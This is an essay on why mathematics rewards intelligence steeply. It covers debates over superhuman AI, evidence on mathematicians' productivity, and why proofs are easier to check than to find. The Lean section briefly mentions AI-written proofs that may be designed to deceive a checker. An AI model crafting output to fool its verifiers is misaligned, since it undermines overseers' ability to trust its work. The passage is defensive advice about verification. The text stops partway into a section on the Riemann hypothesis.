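# Why mathematics rewards intelligence so steeply, and which other problems do

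## What steep and flat returns to skill mean

Returns to skill are steep when a modest difference in ability makes an enormous difference to what a person gets done, and flat when it makes hardly any. Most work falls somewhere in between. Mathematics is the usual example of steep returns. A few mathematicians have proved theorems that everyone else who tried had failed to prove, and AI systems have made some of their fastest gains in mathematics, including a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Picking lottery numbers is the extreme case of flat returns, since no amount of cleverness helps.

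Returns to skill measure how much more a person or system achieves for a given increase in cognitive ability. On a graph of achievement against ability, they are the slope of the curve. Returns are steep where a little more ability brings much more achievement and flat where it brings little, and the same curve can have both steep and flat stretches. The idea matters for AI because people who agree that machines will outthink humans still disagree about how much more the machines could achieve as a result. A system that proves theorems no human can prove may or may not be equally far ahead at curing a disease or winning an election.

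### Three quantities that share the name

Suppose someone of ability s achieves f(s) on average at some kind of problem, plus or minus a random amount e that doesn't depend on ability. The return to skill is f′(s), the slope of f at s. People use this phrase and similar ones to mean three different things.

The spread of achievement among people depends on more than the slope of returns to skill. If abilities differ only a little, the variance of achievement is roughly f′(s)² × Var(s) + Var(e). A wide spread can therefore come from a steep slope, f′(s), from large differences in ability, s, or from luck, e. A narrow spread may just mean that people have similar abilities.

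Another quantity is the gain from making one mind more able, f(s₂) − f(s₁). Most arguments about superhuman AI are about this gain, with s₂ above any human's skill. Comparing people gives at best the slope of f over the human range, and the slope may change beyond it.

The gain from adding more minds, or more thinking time, at the same level of ability can differ greatly from the gain from making one mind better. In Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player alive, beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) to argue that human minds combine poorly, presumably because speech connects them so slowly. But this was a single game, and other ways of pooling the players' judgement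 might have worked better.

Chess also shows how easily these quantities are confused. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compared the exponential growth of computing power, which doubled about every 18 months, with the ratings of chess programs, which rose nearly linearly for more than thirty years. The post suggested that AI designing better AI might follow the same pattern: if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. But the inputs in the chess example were computing power and better algorithms, while the input in the conclusion is the designer's intelligence, so extending the pattern from one to the other is a guess, as the post more or less acknowledges.

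Whether returns to skill look steep or flat also depends on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. That is odds of 16 to 9, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor of about 1.8, so a 1,000-point lead gives odds of more than 300 to 1. A straight line in rating is therefore an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both measures are valid, so a claim about returns to skill needs to state what counts as achievement, and many such claims do not.

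### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the limits of clever people

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made the case for flat returns in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was arguing against the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine slightly better than humans at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, at increasing speed. Chollet replied that intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a surrounding culture, and that these limit people more than their brains do. If brainpower were the deciding factor, he argued, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and gain control over the world around them. In his view they don't, so a superhuman AI in the modern world would probably not do much better than a smart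 contemporary human.

More recently, Chollet has added that there is an upper bound on how useful intelligence can be. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is close to a sphere, further work changes very little.

Yudkowsky made two objections to the test. He answered the claim that brilliant people achieve nothing out of proportion by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, a reply he borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His main objection was that the test covers the wrong range, because humans are all close to the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. It also could not have held much new machinery, because a trait that needs ten separate genetic parts, each present in half the population, comes together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for natural selection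 to build on it. A chimpanzee reasoning as Chollet did could look at the cleverest chimpanzees, see that none of them built rockets, and conclude that no animal would ever reach the Moon.

His other example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it reinvented the whole art of Go and beat the masters, which no human could have done alone. For Go, at least, the best human performance didn't show how well the game could be played.

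These replies seem enough to show that we can't generalize from human geniuses to all possible minds. They are weaker evidence that returns are steep in general. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can easily play millions of games, so Go doesn't show what happens in problems where nobody can quickly tell whether a move was good. The comparison with chimpanzees is broader but harder to interpret, because humans have thousands of years of accumulated knowledge as well as different brains.

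Chollet had also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that nearly all of those problems have no pattern, while the real world does. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule's estimate soon approaches the coin's true bias, and if the coin is fair, the rule predicts almost as well as assuming even odds, so it works well in any world with steady frequencies. This answers Chollet's appeal to the theorem but doesn't show how much a better reasoner gains on any particular problem.

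The two men may disagree less on that question than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. That would be a huge gain, but 95% less than the thousandfold speedup in thinking, because of other constraints.

### What else has to be in place

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to investigate the quarrel field by field. He suggested that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists talk about the marginal returns to labour or land. For example, an air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. He suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over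 what period. Some economists have taken up the idea, including Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who opens a paper on AI with the passage.

Amodei listed five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals don't grow faster because the experimenter is clever, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where accelerator data can't settle which of the competing theories is right. Some systems are too complex to predict. Human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down, and physical laws set unbreakable limits.

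In a chaotic system, a small error ε in measuring the present grows roughly as ε × e^(λt), where λ is a constant of the system. A forecast therefore stays within a tolerance Δ until t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε). Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 6.9/λ to that time, and another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount again. The returns flatten because errors grow exponentially, however clever the forecaster is.

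Amodei thinks constraints heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it can later be used to get around many of them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. He therefore does not conclude that returns are low. He also believes that a few basic discoveries drive most progress in biology and that returns to intelligence are high for those. Part of his evidence is that the same few researchers make them repeatedly. He is inferring how much intelligence improves results from how much researchers' results differ. That inference is fair but limited, because repeated success by the same people is hard to attribute to luck but could reflect better laboratories and funding.

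The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan sorts the limits on human performance into three kinds. Computational limits hold people back in chess, where a machine wins by examining far more positions. Intrinsic limits apply to writing, where the task itself may leave little room to improve on the best humans. Medical research is limited by knowledge, because nobody has yet collected the facts that would settle a question. More thinking power directly removes only the computational limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks are not like chess.

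They give their reasons in a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In many areas, they argue, much of the remaining error can't be removed, because events are partly random and trained people already perform close to the limit. They make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also object to comparisons with chimpanzees. They argue that modern humans are vastly more powerful than their distant ancestors because of knowledge and technology, since human bodies and brains are much the same. For that reason they compare AI with people who are using AI, who are much harder to beat than people working alone.

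The claim that humans are near the limit is the weak point. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay of February 2025, points out that a cheap phone multiplies more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Human brains are badly suited to multiplication, which is not itself hard. According to the essay, human research ability could be close to some universal limit, but there is no evidence that it is. People tend to learn how far they were from the limit only after a machine has passed them, and several tasks that once seemed unlike chess now seem similar to it. Neither side can settle the matter by counting tasks in advance, so it is better to ask which features of a problem make extra ability useful.

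### The argument from mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to start because its returns to skill look steep and its features are unusually clear.

1. Mathematics rewards skill steeply.
2. It does so because its results are checkable, accumulate, face no opponent and carry no noise.
3. AI's gains in mathematics have the same causes.
4. Most practical problems lack these features.
5. So success in mathematics does not predict equal success elsewhere.

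A problem is checkable if people can reliably tell whether a proposed answer is right with far less effort than it takes to find one. Results accumulate when they stay true and later work can build on them. Noise is variation in outcomes that does not come from the quality of the work.

The conclusion depends mostly on premise 2, but mathematics might be steep simply because it needs almost nothing except thought. Mathematicians do not have to wait for cell cultures or recruit patients, so they avoid most of Amodei's limiting factors. Chess is also a problem for the premise. It has an opponent, and winning one game does not bring a player closer to winning the next, yet machines far surpassed humans at it. So the four features cannot all be necessary for steep returns, and how much each contributes is an open question. The conclusion is also narrow enough to remain true even if AI did superbly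 at everything, as long as the evidence for that came from outside mathematics.

### How a computer checks a proof

The strictest form of checking in mathematics is the formal proof, which is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. The one most used in recent AI work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user imports the definitions and theorems she needs, writes the statement she wants to prove, and then writes the proof, as Rothgang describes in *Introduction to Mathlib*. Lean is not an AI, but an AI system can use it in the same way.

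Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`

The part before `:=` is the statement. The word `decide` tells Lean to compute whether the statement is true and, if so, build a proof. Lean accepts this line. If the statement is changed to `1 ≠ 1`, Lean rejects it and reports that the proposition is false. Serious theorems need far longer proofs, and most can't be proved by any such automatic procedure, but Lean checks the finished proofs in the same way.

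A small program inside Lean called the kernel performs that test, accepting or rejecting each step. The rest of Lean exists to help the user and may contain mistakes. As *What is the kernel?* explains, Lean translates finished proofs into a minimal language, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the rest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends more caution with proofs that may be designed to deceive, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. For these it advises running several independently written kernels.

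No kernel can check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Someone who tries to prove a deep result but mistypes a definition may get a valid proof of something trivial. A person still has to read the statement, or specification, and judge whether it means what it should.

Few proofs would be practical if each began from nothing, so Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions from 588 contributors. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs independent checkers over the entire library, and the fastest took 63 seconds.

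## How unequal achievement among mathematicians is

The argument from mathematics assumes that mathematics rewards skill steeply. Mathematicians differ enormously in what they achieve, and the easiest difference to measure is how many papers they publish. It is much harder to tell how much of that difference comes from ability.

### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of physicists in a set of historical tables. About 60% of these people had made only one contribution, as Coile (1977) recounts in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. Lotka's law is the general form of the pattern:

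A(n) = A(1) / n^a

Here A(n) is the number of authors with n papers, and the exponent a is often nearly 2, according to Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*. With a = 2 and 10,000 authors who have one paper each, the law gives these numbers:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they wrote in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
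| 100 | 1 | 100 |

If no author writes more than 100 papers, the 6% who write ten or more produce about 45% of all papers. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for a large share of the total.

The number of papers per mathematician also has a heavy tail, though it doesn't quite follow Lotka's law. Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, drew 401 random author profiles from MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of publications. The median author had three papers and the mean was 12.5, while the most prolific tenth had about 29 or more. Only 32% had a single paper, whereas Lotka's exponent of 2 implies 61%. An exponent of about 1.4 would match both that share and the median. The number of people citing each author was even more unequal, with a median of 4 and a maximum of 2,184.

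These figures cover a broader group than the word "mathematician" suggests. The most common fields in the sample were operations research, statistics and computer science, and number theory accounted for under 2%. Career totals also partly reflect how long people stay in research. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, reported in the 1970s that authors differ more in how many years they spend doing research than in how fast they publish. Many authors with only one paper probably published their thesis work and then left research.

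Achievement is skewed in other sciences too. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked at more than 15 million researchers in all sciences who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% published every year, but their names were on 41% of the papers and 87% of the most highly cited ones, according to *Physics Today*'s *Fewer than 1% of scientists publish yearly* (2014). Ioannidis suggested that many of these researchers run laboratories and share the credit for everything their groups produce.

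Psychologists and management researchers have found heavy tails in job performance well outside science. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, they counted papers for professors in 50 disciplines, awards and nominations for entertainers, re-elections for politicians, and scores or wins for athletes. WGBH's *Put away the bell curve* (2014) reports that in 186 of the 198 groups, a small minority produced a disproportionate share of the total.

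O'Boyle and Aguinis asked whether a bell curve or a power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's, described each group better. A symmetrical bell curve was never likely to fit, because nobody can win fewer than zero awards and most people win none, so fitting better than a bell curve is only weak evidence for a power law. Some of the inequality also comes from the rules, since when a prize has one winner, people who are nearly the best get the same result as everybody else. And if physics professors, cricketers and re-elected politicians all show the same kind of tail, the tail doesn't distinguish mathematics from other fields.

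### Unequal output from equal ability

Steep returns to skill would produce a heavy tail in achievement. A good paper might require finding a promising problem, knowing the right tools, having an idea, making it work and explaining it well. If these abilities multiply, someone 50% better at each would be nearly eight times (1.5⁵) as productive. But luck can produce the same tail among people of identical ability, as Price showed with a simple game in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976).

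Each player in the game has an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. She draws a ball and puts it back. Red is a success, such as a published paper, and she adds another red ball to the urn. Black ends her game. After n successes the urn holds n + 1 red balls and one black, so her chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of at least n successes is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

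Out of 1,000 players, about 500 never succeed and about ten succeed 99 times or more. The share with exactly n successes is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which falls off as 1/n² for large n, as in Lotka's law. The players don't differ in ability, so the return to skill in this game is zero. Price's more general version fits real authors fairly well. For a population of a million, it predicts a highest total of about 3,400 papers, and the record he knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell.

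Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Credit then brings jobs, students and free time, which make the next success easier.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the idea in 2006, using a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where each visitor also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in these worlds than among visitors who chose independently. They were also less predictable, because the same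 song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Unlike a pop song's success, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many people admire it. But reputation can affect nearly everything else in mathematics, including who gets a research post, which theorems people read and cite, and who wins prizes. So counts of papers, citations and awards can't by themselves show how steeply mathematics rewards skill. Researchers also need a measure of ability from before the reputations formed.

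### Test scores that come before the theorems

The longest-running attempt is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. Its researchers gave children of about 13 the SAT, a test for university applicants. At that age, the SAT is hard enough to distinguish the very able from the merely able, which an ordinary school test can't do. The study is tracking 5,000 people over 50 years, according to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007).

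The participants have done very well on the whole. In two of the study's groups, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university four decades later, and the members had together published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, 2015). Another group consisted of about 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them held a doctorate, including doctorates in law and medicine (Vanderbilt University, 2014).

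Totals like these mostly show that clever children tend to become successful adults. The relevant comparison for returns to skill is within the top 1%. The study's researchers divided that group into quarters by their maths scores at 13, and the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers than the bottom quarter. This contradicts the popular idea that ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough. But most of these people did not become mathematicians, so the result is about science and the professions in general.

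The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, gives more direct evidence. Contestants solve six problems worth seven points each, so the top score is 42. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of doctorates and publications. The average score was 16. Comparing people from the same country and the same year's contest, they found that each extra point went with

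- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, where the average was 22%;
- about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations;
- a 0.12 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of distinction that about 0.9% achieved.

Relative to the averages, one point adds about 5% to the chance of a doctorate and about 13% to the chance of speaking at the congress. The increase is larger for the rarer achievement, as one would expect if mathematics rewards ability most at the top. Points on the two hardest problems also predicted more than points on the other four, and nearly twice as much for speaking at the congress.

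Agarwal and Gaule also found that, among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as graduates of the top ten departments. This multiple is uncertain because it rests on a handful of winners among 145 gold medallists. The Fields Medal also goes only to people aged 40 or younger, which favours those who start early.

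These scores are better evidence than a skewed publication count because graders mark a teenager's solutions years before she has a career, so later fame can't have raised her score. Cumulative advantage could still enter through the medal, if winning one gets people into better universities or makes them more confident. Agarwal and Gaule checked this in their appendix by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for instance, a score of 30 earned gold and 29 earned silver, though contestants with those scores differ little in ability. They estimated that a better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, so they detected no effect. But the data are also compatible with a rise of six points, and the estimate for gold medals alone is too imprecise to be much use.

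Olympiad contestants with higher scores publish much more on average, but score, country and year together account for only about 14% of the variation in the logarithm of publications. Research involves choosing problems and developing theories over years, while Olympiad problems have known solutions that a contestant must find in hours.

The other school Olympiads provide some evidence on whether mathematics rewards ability more steeply than other sciences do. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched medallists in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology to the winners of 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won a major prize. There was one winner among the chemistry contestants and none among those in biology. In the 2025 version of the paper, the rate for mathematics gold medallists was higher,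 at about 3 in 100.

The mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the informatics or physics contestants won in all fields, including their own. Agarwal and colleagues therefore doubt that the gap between the Olympiads arises because success in biology and chemistry depends more on laboratories, funding and luck. The mathematics contest may be a better test of general problem-solving, or it may attract stronger students because it is older and needs only pen and paper. If so, the gap is due more to differences between the contests than to differences between the sciences.

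### Training, country and access to a career

An Olympiad score measures what a teenager can do, whether that comes from natural ability, practice or both. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much each contributes. The answer matters to anyone who wants to conclude that more intelligent people prove more theorems, and not only that better problem-solvers do, because years of coaching and an unusual love of mathematics could raise both the score and the later output.

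Their comparison of countries shows that a career in mathematics requires much more than a high score. On average, 26% of contestants from high-income countries earned a doctorate in mathematics. Contestants from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn one than those from high-income countries with the same score. That gap is as large as the effect of about 14 Olympiad points, a third of the scale. Contestants from low-income countries also published less and received fewer citations. The paper gives these gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in the logarithm of the count plus one. They mean that the count plus one was about 29% lower for publications and 43% lower for citations.

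There are several possible reasons. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and a talented student there may need a job that pays well soon. Some contestants may have entered mainly to get into a good university, or trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would not mean equal ability. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the contestants as a group would have produced 10% more publications and 17% more citations if those from poorer countries had matched those from high-income countries.

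That estimate leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. The return to mathematical ability therefore depends on where a person lives. Achievement could rise steeply with ability among people who have teachers, time and a route into research, but hardly at all among people who have none of these.

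### What happened when the Soviet mathematicians arrived

Agarwal and Gaule's estimate assumes that extra mathematicians would add to the total and not displace others. The collapse of the Soviet Union let economists test this assumption. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary of research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Many of the newcomers were distinguished. Because Soviet mathematics had been much stronger in some areas than others, Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

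The Americans in the overlapping areas became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write very successful papers. The total output of the Americans already there fell, and the Soviet mathematicians' work made up for the decline. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

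The most likely reason is that universities had a limited number of posts and mathematicians had limited time to read each other's work. If so, individual skill can matter a great deal yet barely affect total output, because a better mathematician gets a post or an audience that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Comparing individuals would then overstate how much mathematics gains from having more able people.

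This interpretation has two caveats. Papers and citations are a poor measure of mathematical progress, because a journal that replaces a routine theorem with a deep one still publishes one paper. The limit also comes from institutions, so it would not stop a person or an AI system without a university post from proving a theorem, though other people would still have to find time to read it.

### How many people it takes

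Mathematicians tend to work in small teams, which is another reason to think that individual ability matters unusually much in mathematics. A mathematician can often finish a project alone, while a brilliant laboratory scientist usually needs other people to run experiments on her ideas, so her ability is only one of many things that determine the result.

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of nearly 20 million papers. Between 1955 and 2000 the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In mathematics it rose from 1.22 to 1.84, and the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Mathematicians may be collaborating more partly because they now have more to learn before they can produce new results.

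The trend has continued. By 2023 papers in number theory, algebra and topology had about 2.2 authors on average, while those in optimization and computing had more than four. In 2017 Brunson estimated, from articles published between 1999 and 2007, that biomedical papers were gaining about one author per decade. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi also found that papers by teams were increasingly cited more than papers by single authors, so although mathematicians can work alone, that isn't necessarily the best use of a talented person.

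Small teams are consistent with steep individual returns but don't prove them, since mathematicians would need fewer colleagues than chemists even if all mathematicians were equally able. Author counts also don't show how the work was divided. Laboratory scientists often have distinct roles, but mathematicians tend to develop an idea together in conversation and then list their names alphabetically, so readers can rarely tell who had the idea, even when a paper has only two authors.

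## Why a proof is easier to check than to find

Readers of a mathematics paper can tell whether its proof works, usually with far less effort than the authors spent finding it. This gap between finding and checking is the first of the four features in the argument from mathematics.

A proof kernel, a test suite, an experiment or a careful reader can check a proposed answer, but a problem is checkable only if the check is reliable and takes little effort. An unreliable checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In mathematics, accepting a wrong answer is usually worse, because other people may build on it.

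Checking an answer includes the work of putting it into a form the checker can read. For formal proofs, that work used to be enormous. Thomas Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Mathematicians could always check proofs by reading them, but formally checking long new proofs has only recently become easy.

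### Puzzles that are quick to check

A logic problem called 3-SAT shows how large the gap can be. The solver has to make each variable true or false so that every bracket contains at least one true item:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Making all three variables true satisfies every bracket, and a reader can confirm this by looking at each bracket once. Making a and c true and b false fails at the second bracket. Three variables give only eight combinations to try, but 300 variables give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer can still check any one of them almost instantly.

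Clever methods avoid most of this search, and in October 2026 AI systems found one that runs much faster than most experts had thought possible, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But nobody has found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a supporting answer that a computer can check within a time limit of the same kind. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it.

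The question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP if n counts towards the size of the problem, because a computer can quickly check any proposed proof. Trying every string of up to n symbols would answer the question in principle. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so a mathematician's skill lies largely in finding a proof without trying them all.

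Factors are also easier to check than to find. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

### Wei's verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

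1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

Formal proofs have most of the five properties that Wei lists. Their correctness is objective, many can be checked at once, and the checks are reliable. Most can also be checked quickly. But checking doesn't show how close a failed proof came, since a proof with one small gap fails just as a page of nonsense does. Wei suggests averaging over many problems, so that a system that solves 60% scores better than one that solves 50%.

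A task that is slow to check can also be made trivial to check. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and a good set of tests does it for a programming exercise. Other tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test.

The "law" is more of a rule of thumb, because Wei doesn't say how to measure either quantity. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these were easy to check. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. That leaves few of them for comparison, so his evidence is weaker than it looks.

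### An argument of 500 steps

A checker also changes which abilities matter. Suppose Anna and Ben each write an argument of 500 steps. Anna gets each step right with probability 0.99 and Ben with probability 0.999, and their mistakes are independent. Anna's whole argument has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of being right, while Ben's has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance. Ben makes a tenth as many mistakes and is about 92 times as likely to produce a correct argument.

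If Anna and Ben have a perfect checker that judges only finished arguments, and they start again after each failure, Anna needs about 152 full attempts on average and Ben fewer than two. If the checker judges every step, they repeat only the steps that fail, and the difference between them almost disappears.

| | Anna (0.99) | Ben (0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a first attempt is wholly right | 0.7% | 61% |
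| Average number of steps written, checking only at the end | 76,000 | 820 |
| Average number of steps written, checking every step | 505 | 501 |

A checker at every step makes accuracy much less important. A careless person or AI system that is fast, or can make many attempts, does nearly as well as a careful one.

Ideas still matter when every step can be checked. The average number of attempts needed is the sum of 1/p over all the steps, where p is the chance of getting that step right. One very hard step can account for most of this sum. Suppose the argument depends on an insight that Anna has once in 10,000 tries and Ben once in 100, and the other steps take each of them about 500 attempts in total. Anna then needs about 10,500 attempts and Ben about 600. Checking can't help Anna if the insight would never occur to her. It also doesn't help her choose a route, because any number of steps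 can be valid without bringing her closer to a proof.

This complicates the claim that checkability makes the returns to skill steep. A checker makes extra care less valuable, though the returns to insight stay steep. It also lets people benefit from rare successes. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the success is nearly useless unless people can tell which attempt it was.

### Is checking easier in general?

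John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking is not generally easier than finding. He says people get the impression that it is from problems in NP, a class that includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since the program can just print "hello" and stop. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program might test whole numbers in turn and stop at the first counterexample to some conjecture. It halts only if the conjecture is false, so deciding whether it halts means settling the conjecture.

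The usual reply is that whoever wants the program can ask for a proof along with it, and reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high doesn't need an instrument precise enough to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because she can ask for a taller pile.

This works less well when the supplier wants to deceive her. A security hole in software is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that there are no holes is much harder, because a single one anywhere makes the software insecure. A reviewer who reports holes one at a time never quite establishes that none remain.

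Wentworth is right about arbitrary objects, but the replies show that how easy an answer is to check depends on its form. It is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes, but easy if you are also given the primes. A proof, like the two primes, makes the answer easier to check, and mathematicians require one before they count a theorem as established. Without a proof, checking the claim that a conjecture is true is as hard as proving the conjecture.

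### Theorems with enormous proofs

Even with perfect checking, some mathematical problems can't be solved by any algorithm. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D will halt and halting if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

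It follows that no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, because "this program halts" is a mathematical statement. Kurt Gödel had already shown that if a consistent list of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic and a computer could write it out, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

Some theorems have only enormous proofs. For any computable limit on proof length for theorems n symbols long, such as 2ⁿ or a tower of n twos, some theorem has no proof that short. Otherwise, a computer could find out whether a statement has a proof by trying every string up to the limit. That would solve the unsolvable halting problem, because the record of a halting program's run is a proof that it halts, and sound axioms never prove that a program halts when it doesn't.

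No amount of intelligence would let a mathematician write out a proof too long for the universe to hold. She might find new axioms that shorten it, but other people would then have to decide whether to trust those axioms, and a proof-checking kernel can't settle that. So for some theorems there is a limit to how much skill can help. Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about are beyond that limit. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be within it, after resisting mathematicians for 167 years.

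### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

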